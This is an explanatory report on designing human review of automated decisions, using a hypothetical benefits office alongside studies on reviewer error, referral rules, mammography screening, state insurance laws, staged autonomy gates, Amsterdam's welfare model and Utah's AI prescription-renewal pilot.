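| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 1,080 | 964 | 116 |
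| Either of two can override | 1,836 | 1,918 | −82 |
| Both of two must agree to override | 324 | 10 | 314 |
| A third settles disagreements | 778 | 29 | 749 |

If either reviewer can override alone, the two catch the most errors but also make so many false overrides that the office would do better with no review. Calling in a third reviewer works much better, because a false override then requires two people to make the same uncommon mistake. The third reviewer would have about 3,400 files to read, few enough to leave time to phone employers.

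In practice, reviewers' mistakes are correlated. Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which, if one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed, since one study found that it reduced the prevalence effect and another found that it did not. If two reviewers at the benefits office always made the same mistakes, the net reduction would fall back to 116 errors, while the review would take twice as much staff time. A second reader would probably help more by looking at different evidence than by rereading the same page.

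### Written reasons

The EDPS notes that reviewers might have to explain why they reject an output. If accepting it takes only one click, a busy reviewer has a reason to accept. An organisation can remove this difference in effort by asking for a written reason either way.

The benefits office would also learn more from a written reason that cites evidence, such as "March payslip matches the wage record", than from a signature, because the reviewer could not honestly write it without opening the payslip. At two minutes a file, written reasons would take about 3,300 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. This argument rests on reviewers' incentives, and the office would need to test it, since reviewers might paste the same sentence into every file.

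### Explanations of the output

Organisations can also have the software explain its recommendations, but the studies that the EDPS summarises have mixed results on whether this helps reviewers. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients, some with a system's recommendations. When wrong recommendations came with limited but easily understood explanations, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations can increase overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and being right benefits them.

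Jacobs and Vasconcelos both used simple explanations, so simplicity alone cannot account for the difference. A more likely reason is that some explanations make an answer easier to check, while others only make it sound better. "Refused because income exceeds the limit" is clear but gives the reviewer nothing to check, whereas with "Refused because the March wage is double the February wage" the reviewer would know to look at the cook's payslips. The reviewer still has to want to look, which may be why incentives matter.

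The EDPS warns that explanation tools usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may not show its limits in unusual ones, where a reviewer is most needed. A coherent explanation can then make the reviewer too confident in a bad decision.

### Loss of skill

All these measures assume reviewers know how to make the decision themselves. They may gradually lose that ability if software does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search.

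*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after statistical adjustment. However, Budzyń and colleagues did not assign colonoscopies to the two periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part or all of the drop.

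A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
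|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the analysis adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly from before to afterwards.

The Norwegian trial is not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss fades once doctors stop using AI. Their trial also had weaknesses. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14, and doctors who are still learning may improve over two years for reasons unrelated to AI.

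Other studies are also more reassuring than the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held up over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, though they studied only six doctors. Overall, the evidence supports watching for skill loss more than it supports a firm belief that AI erodes skill.

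If people do lose skill while using a system, reviewers are at risk because they use one every day. They may be at greater risk than colonoscopists, who still search for themselves when AI assists them, because a benefits reviewer may only confirm finished decisions. A reviewer hired after the software arrived may never have decided a claim alone. The benefits office could have each reviewer decide some claims every week without seeing the software's output, and check whether those decisions get worse over time.

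## Choosing which cases go to a person

An organisation can also make better use of its reviewers by giving them fewer cases. Under selective referral, the software decides the cases it will probably get right and refers the rest to reviewers. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), online platforms commonly moderate content this way. A model catches the obviously prohibited posts, and people judge the ambiguous ones.

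### When a referral is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, and *q* the chance that the decision will be wrong after a reviewer has dealt with it. An error costs *L* and a review costs *c*. On average, a referral prevents a loss of (p − q) × L, so the organisation should refer the case when

(p − q) × L > c

Suppose the benefits office refers the 10,000 claims its software is least certain about, and these contain 1,800 of the 3,600 errors. Its reviewers still catch 30% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct decisions. They would correct 540 errors and introduce 82, a net gain of 458. That is about four times the gain from reviewing all 100,000 claims, with a tenth as many reviews.

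The office does better because reviewing the other 90,000 claims would add errors overall. Reviewers would correct another 540 errors but wrongly override 882 correct decisions. In the formula, p averages 18% and q about 13.4% for the referred claims. For the other claims, p averages 2% and q about 2.4%, so the office should not review them even if reviews were free.

The stakes determine how far down the list the office should go. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, these reviewers should see every claim with p above about 10%. If an error costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold drops to about 3.5%. It never drops below 3.2%, the break-even rate for these reviewers.

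With fewer files to review, two full-time employees would also have about 20 minutes per claim instead of two, which is enough to ring an employer. If this doubled the share of errors they caught, they would correct 1,080 errors, as many as if they had reviewed every claim and caught errors at the old rate. More than one in six of the files they reviewed would contain an error, so the prevalence effect should also be weaker.

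### Calibration

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of p. A system is calibrated if its stated chances of error match the actual error rates, so that of the claims it gives an 18% chance of error, 18% are wrong. The office could test this by grouping past claims by their stated chance of error and having careful reviewers count the errors in each group.

A calibrated system can still be useless for referral. Software that gave every claim a 3.6% chance of error, the overall error rate, would be perfectly calibrated, but the office could not use it to choose which claims to refer. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, which requires the stated chance within each group to equal that group's average error rate. Finer groups make the stated chance more informative about a single case.

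Software can also be calibrated for claimants as a whole but not for particular groups. Suppose it estimates a 4% chance of error for both restaurant workers and nurses, when the true rates are 7% and 1%. If the groups are the same size, the average is right, but the restaurant workers get too few reviews and the nurses too many.

Organisations can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 20 times and state its confidence. They then fitted a curve that translated this confidence into observed accuracy. The office can use such a curve to estimate how many errors there are among its least certain claims. But the curve hardly changes which claims those are, because it never ranks a less confident answer above a more confident one.

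### Learning to defer

A referral rule based only on the system's confidence leaves out q, and reviewers may struggle with the same cases as the system. Learning-to-defer methods train the rule on the performance of both the system and the reviewers. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

To use it, the office would need past claims with the data, the right answer and a reviewer's own decision. Training penalises a rule each time it leaves a claim to the system and the system is wrong, or refers a claim to the reviewer and the reviewer is wrong. The best rule refers a claim whenever the reviewer is more likely than the system to be right, which is the formula above with c set to zero. Because each penalty is all or nothing, training methods that work by small adjustments cannot minimise the total directly,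 so they minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains.

Recent work tries to make this more practical. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) leaves the model fixed and trains only the referral rule, which would suit an office that cannot alter the software it has bought. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) addresses staff turnover. Existing methods need many decisions from every expert, and substantial retraining when the team changes. In the paper's method, the model lists plausible answers, and the case goes to the expert best at telling those answers apart. In tests on images, this method needed up to 91.3% fewer labelled examples per expert and kept its accuracy when data were scarce.

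Another approach is to limit how often unreviewed decisions are wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' evaluations of AI answers to release as many answers as possible while controlling the error rate among those released. At the benefits office, 2% of the 90,000 decisions not referred to a person are wrong. If the office set a limit of 1%, it would have to refer more claims.

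None of these methods can fully account for what only the reviewer knows. Suppose the software cannot read scanned payslips and has an 80% chance of being right about each claim in a group. A reviewer has a 95% chance if the payslips are in the file and a 60% chance if they are not. If half the files contain payslips, the reviewer's average is 77.5%. The software's best rule is then never to refer these claims, although the reviewer would do better on those with payslips.

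Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rule limited to the system's own data cannot in general avoid such losses. They recommend combining the two judgements, instead of choosing between them, when people know much that the system does not. But a person then has to judge every case, which removes the saving. The office could recover some of the loss more cheaply by recording which files contain payslips.

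### Small gains in recent experiments

Xu and colleagues tested referral on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly. The majority vote among people, drawn from more than 420 participants without special expertise, was correct on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between the model and people scored 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

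One reason was that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The other was that the model's confidence did little to identify those questions, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while unaided people were right only 28.4% of the time, so referring all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Experts might have done better, particularly on the specialist questions.

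Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a larger role for people, at least with an older model. Their participants judged whether statements were true, with predictions from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the other statements to people. This policy significantly outperformed full automation. When participants saw a confident prediction, they gave it too little weight and did worse than the AI alone, mostly because they overrated their own information.

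Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and was barely more accurate than full automation. As p falls, referral remains worthwhile only if reviewers have information that the model lacks.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence that sorting cases can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. A second reading rarely changes the result of a low-risk scan, but it takes up the time of radiologists, who are in short supply.

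*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Scans that the system failed to score got the standard reading.

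The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were supposed to read the scan themselves before turning on the system's marks, which highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers showed the scores to make use of the prevalence effect. They hoped that radiologists who knew how likely cancer was would miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

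Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings after a scan that raised no concern.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
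| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was lower, though the difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, but screening with AI found no more of the low-grade early growths where this is the greatest concern.

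The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from sorting. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's scores and marks, which may have helped them find cancers whether one or two of them read the scan. A radiologist still read every scan, so MASAI supports reducing human review of low-risk cases but not removing it. Human judgement also mattered for the highest-risk scans. The researchers told radiologists to recall women with scans in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women.

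### Letting software approve but not refuse

Organisations can also choose cases by outcome, letting the software approve applications by itself but leaving every refusal to a person. A wrongful refusal often harms the applicant far more than a wrongful approval harms the organisation. L is then higher for refusals, which can justify a review even when p is fairly low.

At the benefits office, reviewers of the same skill would produce these results:

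| Claims reviewed | Files | Errors in them | Corrected | Introduced | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100,000 | 3,600 | 1,080 | 964 | 116 |
| Least certain claims | 10,000 | 1,800 | 540 | 82 | 458 |
| All proposed refusals | 20,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 180 | 420 |

Reviewing the proposed refusals takes twice as much work as reviewing the least certain claims, for a slightly smaller net gain. But it cuts wrongful refusals from 2,000 to 1,400, whereas reviewing every claim would raise them to 2,184. Reviewers who see only proposed refusals cannot turn a correct approval into a wrongful refusal. However, they never see the 1,600 wrongful approvals, and they add 180 more by overturning correct refusals.

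A growing number of US states impose a version of this rule on health insurers, which often decide whether to pay for a treatment before it is given. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed provider with the relevant competence may make the final decision on whether care is medically necessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

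The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes several later laws. Since July 2026, Iowa has let AI do the initial review of a request, but AI cannot be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care on grounds of medical necessity. From January 2027, Georgia will bar AI from issuing a denial until a suitably qualified clinician has taken part in a review. Utah will require whoever denies care on medical grounds to exercise independent medical judgement. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Washington's law also makes insurers report how many requests they deny with the aid of AI.

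KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes large gaps in these laws. Most cover only judgements of medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the plan excludes that kind of care. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through an employer. Federal rules do require a health professional to review medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome.

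In an article by KFF Health News, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz objects that most of the state bills he has seen require a person to sign off on an AI's proposed decision without specifying what that means. A doctor who approves denials in bulk might satisfy such a law while catching almost no errors. Insurers dispute that they use AI this way. WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026) reports that Cigna's chief executive told Congress AI is "never used for a denial". Cigna also faces a lawsuit over how it denies claims. Washington's figures will show how often AI contributes to denials, but not how many of those denials are wrong.

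### Confident errors, unfamiliar cases and full queues

Sending cases to a person only when the system's confidence is low misses the errors it makes with high confidence. At the benefits office, the 90,000 claims that no reviewer sees include 1,800 errors, and the error in the cook's claim could easily be one of them. Two months of the cook's pay were recorded as one month's, so the cook appears to earn far more than the limit and the software is unlikely to be uncertain. A reviewer would see the cook's file if the office referred every refusal, or every claim where the claimant's form conflicts with the wage record, however confident the software was.

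Better software may not remove these blind spots. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of an AI system for mammograms, including the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The upgrade mainly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval-cancer scans would have had only one reader, although some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time.

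Unfamiliar cases cause a different problem, because software calibrated on past claims may not be well calibrated on new kinds of claim. Suppose a large employer starts reporting wages every four weeks instead of every month. The software might misread thousands of records with its usual confidence, because each one looks like an ordinary monthly wage. The office could refer all claims affected by such a change to a person until it had checked enough of them to recalibrate the software. As a similar safeguard, MASAI gave scans without a score the full standard reading.

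Even if the software correctly identifies uncertain cases, it may refer more than reviewers can handle. The reviewers' error rate, q, then rises as the queue grows. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this by training the referral rule on simulated reviewers whose accuracy declines as their workload grows. At the benefits office, if overwork reduced the share of errors caught from 30% to 20% and doubled false overrides to 2%, the net gain from the 10,000 referrals would fall from 458 to 196.

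The office could limit its reviewers' workload by referring a fixed number of claims each day, but on days with many very uncertain claims, some would then go through unreviewed. If it instead referred every claim above a fixed level of uncertainty, the queue would grow on those days. Where only a person may refuse a claim, a long queue also harms applicants, because a family that waits three months for a reviewer has no money in the meantime.

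## Staged autonomy: stages, tests for promotion and ways back

The benefits office has to know how often its software errs to refer the right cases, but it has no record of errors for a new system. Under staged autonomy, the office builds that record while people are still in control, and the software must pass a test, called a gate, before each reduction in review.

The idea that autonomy comes in degrees goes back to research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts on its own and decides whether to tell anyone. Such scales describe the levels but not when to move between them. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose rules for this. Each of a system's skills has its own level, promotion requires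 both evidence and a person's recorded approval, and demotion is automatic. Weber and Taneja work for a company that develops this approach, and they have tried it only in a small pilot.

Aviation shows why it makes sense to expand a system's use in stages. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, but a new aircraft type might make only about a thousand test flights before certification. Those test flights cannot show that the type will fly safely for decades. Together with evidence about how engineers built the software, they may be enough to justify flying the few aircraft in service during the first six months. Their record then supports flying a larger fleet in the next six.

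### From silent running to sampled review

The benefits office could introduce its software in five stages. The first is silent running, also called shadow mode. Staff decide claims as before while the software processes the same claims, and nobody handling them sees its output. The software's errors cannot affect claimants, and its output cannot sway the staff, so cases where staff and software disagree are worth studying. Agreement is weaker evidence, because staff and software that both relied on the wrong wage record would both refuse the cook. Someone therefore has to check a share of the claims against payslips. Medical researchers often omit this step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true.

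Silent running can expose faults that earlier tests missed. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for an obstruction. In earlier tests, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys, including 387 that were not obstructed. The main cause was a change in image format, from JPEG files in training to PNG files in the trial. Converting the new images raised the figure to 85%, and a retrained model reached 91% in a second silent trial. The clinicians never saw the predictions, so the fault did not affect any infant's care.

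Silent running cannot show how people respond to the output. In the advisory stage, staff still decide each claim but see the system's recommendation. The office learns whether the advice saves time and improves decisions, but bad advice can now cause harm if staff follow it. Agreement between staff and the system also becomes a poor measure of accuracy, because the advice influences what staff decide.

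In the approval stage, the software drafts the decision and a reviewer releases it. The office can now count how often reviewers override the software. Because a low count may just mean that reviewers are inattentive, Weber and Taneja recommend planting test cases among the real ones.

In the next stage, decisions take effect at once, and staff review all of them afterwards. Staff see for the first time what happens when the software acts alone, including complaints and mistaken payments. In the last stage, staff review only a sample.

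With the office's usual figures, 1,000 claims contain 36 errors, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors they see. The stages then compare as follows:

| Stage | Software's errors that take effect | Errors corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | 0 | None to correct |
| Advice | Depends on how often staff follow it | None |
| Approval | 25 | None |
| Full review afterwards | 36 | 11 |
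| Review of one claim in ten afterwards | 36 | 1 |

The reviewers also add about 10 errors per 1,000 files they read, by overriding correct decisions. Moving from approving decisions beforehand to reviewing all of them afterwards saves no staff time, and its main drawback is that 11 more people per 1,000 suffer an error before someone corrects it. The last step saves nine tenths of the work but gives up nearly all the corrections, so it needs the strongest evidence.

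### How much a run without errors proves

The simplest gate is a run of cases without an error. Let *e* be the system's error rate and *n* the number of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

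e ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate, because a system with a higher rate would produce a run without errors less than 5% of the time.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper limit | Chance that a system with a 1% error rate passes | Chance that a system with a 0.1% error rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 63% |

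After 250 cases without an error, the office's error rate could still be 1.2%, or 1,200 wrong decisions a year. Physicians check the same number of patients at the start of Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, according to JAMA Health Forum's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

The limit does not mean that 95% of the systems that pass have error rates below 1.2%. Suppose 100 systems take the 250-case test, 90 with an error rate of 1% and ten with a rate of 0.1%. About seven of the worse systems and eight of the better ones would pass, so nearly half of the systems that pass would have the higher error rate.

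Some proposed promotion tests use much smaller samples. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes four levels of trust for AI agents that release software. An agent leaves the lowest level once at least 85% of its recommendations over 30 decisions are accurate. An agent that is right only 75% of the time would pass that test about one time in ten. The highest level requires 100 releases with a 95% success rate and no policy violations, but an agent with that record could still have a long-run violation rate of 3%.

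The arithmetic also depends on the cases being independent. Suppose the 250 claimants work for 25 employers, and a reporting fault affects either all of an employer's staff or none. The office has tested for that fault only 25 times, and up to about 11% of employers could still have it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates the minimum confidence an assessor should have when test results may be linked in this way.

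### What to settle before the test

An organisation that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any system pass. So before the test begins, the benefits office should write down which errors count, how many it will accept, who judges them and which types of case need their own test.

Some errors matter more than others. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, propose a test for software that estimates whether shoppers are old enough to buy age-restricted goods. To pass, the software must not accept any under-age person in the test set as old enough. Mistakes about adults only mean that a shop assistant has to check their age, so these count towards the software's efficiency, not its safety. Similarly, the benefits office might set a stricter limit for wrongful refusals than for small overpayments. *Artificial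 Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, argues that the evidence should be stronger the closer the output comes to an irreversible action.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the software's age threshold after the test, at the level that gives no failures. They acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. Fixing the threshold before the test avoids the problem, but the organisation then needs a rule for what happens if the software fails.

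A zero-error pass mark is simple but often rejects good systems. A system that errs once in 1,000 cases fails the 250-case gate 22% of the time. If the office instead tested 395 cases and allowed one error, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 1.2%, but this system would fail only about 6% of the time.

Weber and Taneja require the correction rate to be both low and lower than it was three test periods earlier. A system that needed no corrections from the start could never meet the second condition, so their rule would hold back the best systems. A fixed limit, or a comparison with the office's own staff, would avoid this.

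The choice of judge can matter more than the number of cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that when a study finds no harm from a drug, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. At the benefits office, the present software has a 3.6% error rate. With a judge who caught every error, it would pass the 250-case gate about once in 10,000 attempts. The ordinary reviewers catch only 30% of errors. If the office used them as judges and discarded their false alarms, the software would pass about 7% of the time, and a pass with no errors found would rule out only error rates above 4%. The judges should therefore be people who have the payslips, decide without seeing the software's output and gain nothing from a pass.

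Each type of case also needs enough evidence of its own. A random 250 claims would include only about 50 refusals, so finding no errors would still leave an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate among refusals. To lower that limit to 1.2%, the office would need 250 refusals with no errors, so it would have to either wait for about 1,250 claims or select refusals deliberately. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people share with AI agents, recommends checking that performance is stable across shifts, teams and data conditions, but leaves each organisation to set the pass marks.

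### Going back a stage

A system that has passed a gate can become less reliable later. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services, therefore treats promotion as reversible. It recommends returning a system to shadow mode if unsupported actions increase or the data it receives changes. For the benefits office, warning signs would include a jump in overrides, a new wage-record format or a change in the benefit rules.

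An update is another reason to test again, because the existing record describes how the previous version performed. A language-model service can also change while its model stays the same. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists other parts of the service that can alter its behaviour, such as its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters and the rules that route requests between models. An office that buys its software would need a contract requiring the supplier to announce such changes.

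Repeating every stage after every small update would take a lot of work. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a method that takes less work, in which the new version processes the same inputs as the old one but its outputs are not used. The benefits office decides about 1,900 claims a week. If the versions disagreed on 1% of them, reviewers could study those 19 files closely. They would find errors that the update introduced, but not errors that both versions make. The office could then let the new version decide a small share of claims before it took over the rest.

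Evidence gathered before a change still has some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example with an autonomous vehicle that moves to different operating conditions. After 200 test scenarios without a failure in the new conditions, an assessor could have 84.4% confidence in the vehicle. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raised this to about 89.9%, and more of the old evidence would have added little. The gain depends on having reason to believe that the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones.

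*Governed Capability Evolution* also describes ways to go back without switching the software off, such as restoring the previous version, returning the new one to silent running, or restricting it to lower-risk settings. The benefits office might let the software keep approving simple claims while reviewers again decide the refusals.

None of these measures repairs decisions that have already taken effect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an earlier configuration does not undo irreversible effects outside the system. The benefits office would have to reopen the claims that the faulty version decided, which it can do only if it records which version decided each claim.

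Little is known about how well organisations monitor and retire automated systems in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in health care, found many recommendations for doing this but little direct evidence of how organisations do it.

### Objections to staged autonomy

Early cases may not resemble later ones. Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city first ran it on past applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model and its results, found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared.

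In 2023 the city began a live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias had reversed, with Dutch nationals now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer, and was hardly better at choosing them. One likely reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. This does not explain why the bias reversed.

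The pilot revealed that the model was not ready, but applicants whom the model flagged could now face demands for bank records or a home visit. Another silent run, on new applications, might have exposed the same problems without that harm, and it would have let the city keep comparing the model with the caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

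Commercial pressure is harder to test for. Promotion saves money, and the people who run the gate often answer for the budget. Bara (2026) argues in *HAIF*, a framework that has had no field test, that overseeing AI becomes harder to justify as the AI becomes more capable. An organisation under pressure can get a system promoted without falsifying any results, by repeating the test until the system passes. If the gate requires 250 cases without an error, a system with a 1% error rate has only an 8% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 57% chance of passing at least once in ten. If the office instead waited for 250 error-free cases in a row, such a system would reach that mark after about 1,100 cases on average. The office should therefore limit the number of attempts and count every case, including those from failed attempts.

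It also helps if someone outside the project decides whether it goes ahead. After Amsterdam had spent roughly €500,000 on Smart Check, people working on it wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. The politician responsible for social affairs stopped it in November 2023, and later told the council that a pilot with such bias would have been very hard to justify. A company whose profits depend on reducing review may have nobody in that position.

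The last objection is that an organisation may no longer be able to return to an earlier stage. Its reviewers may have lost skill, and it may have too few of them. The benefits office needs about ten full-time employees to approve every claim, but only one to review a tenth of them. If it had let the other nine go, a return to full approval would create a queue from the first day. Approving only the refusals would take about two employees, so the office could keep that many trained and ready. Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers because the pilot had lasted only a few months, although the city's analysis had found that the caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

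## Utah's staged trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company, and the plan is to withdraw doctors' review in three phases. The state has published the contract, some results and its correspondence with critics, so outsiders can examine this example of staged autonomy in unusual detail.

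### What the agreement allows

Utah and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, though it is still titled a draft. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would not enforce certain rules against Doctronic, including the ban on practising without a licence, as long as the company followed an attached plan, which it had written itself. Either side could end the agreement at any time.

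The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list included 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excluded controlled substances.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this information with Surescripts, a national prescription record database. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal.

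A case can reach a physician in three ways. The system escalates complex cases and those where the records conflict or Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can send it to a Doctronic physician. In the later phases, the pharmacist would usually be the only professional to see an AI-approved renewal before the patient received the drug.

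### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed text requires a review of every case.

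The plan starts at the approval stage, without a silent run.

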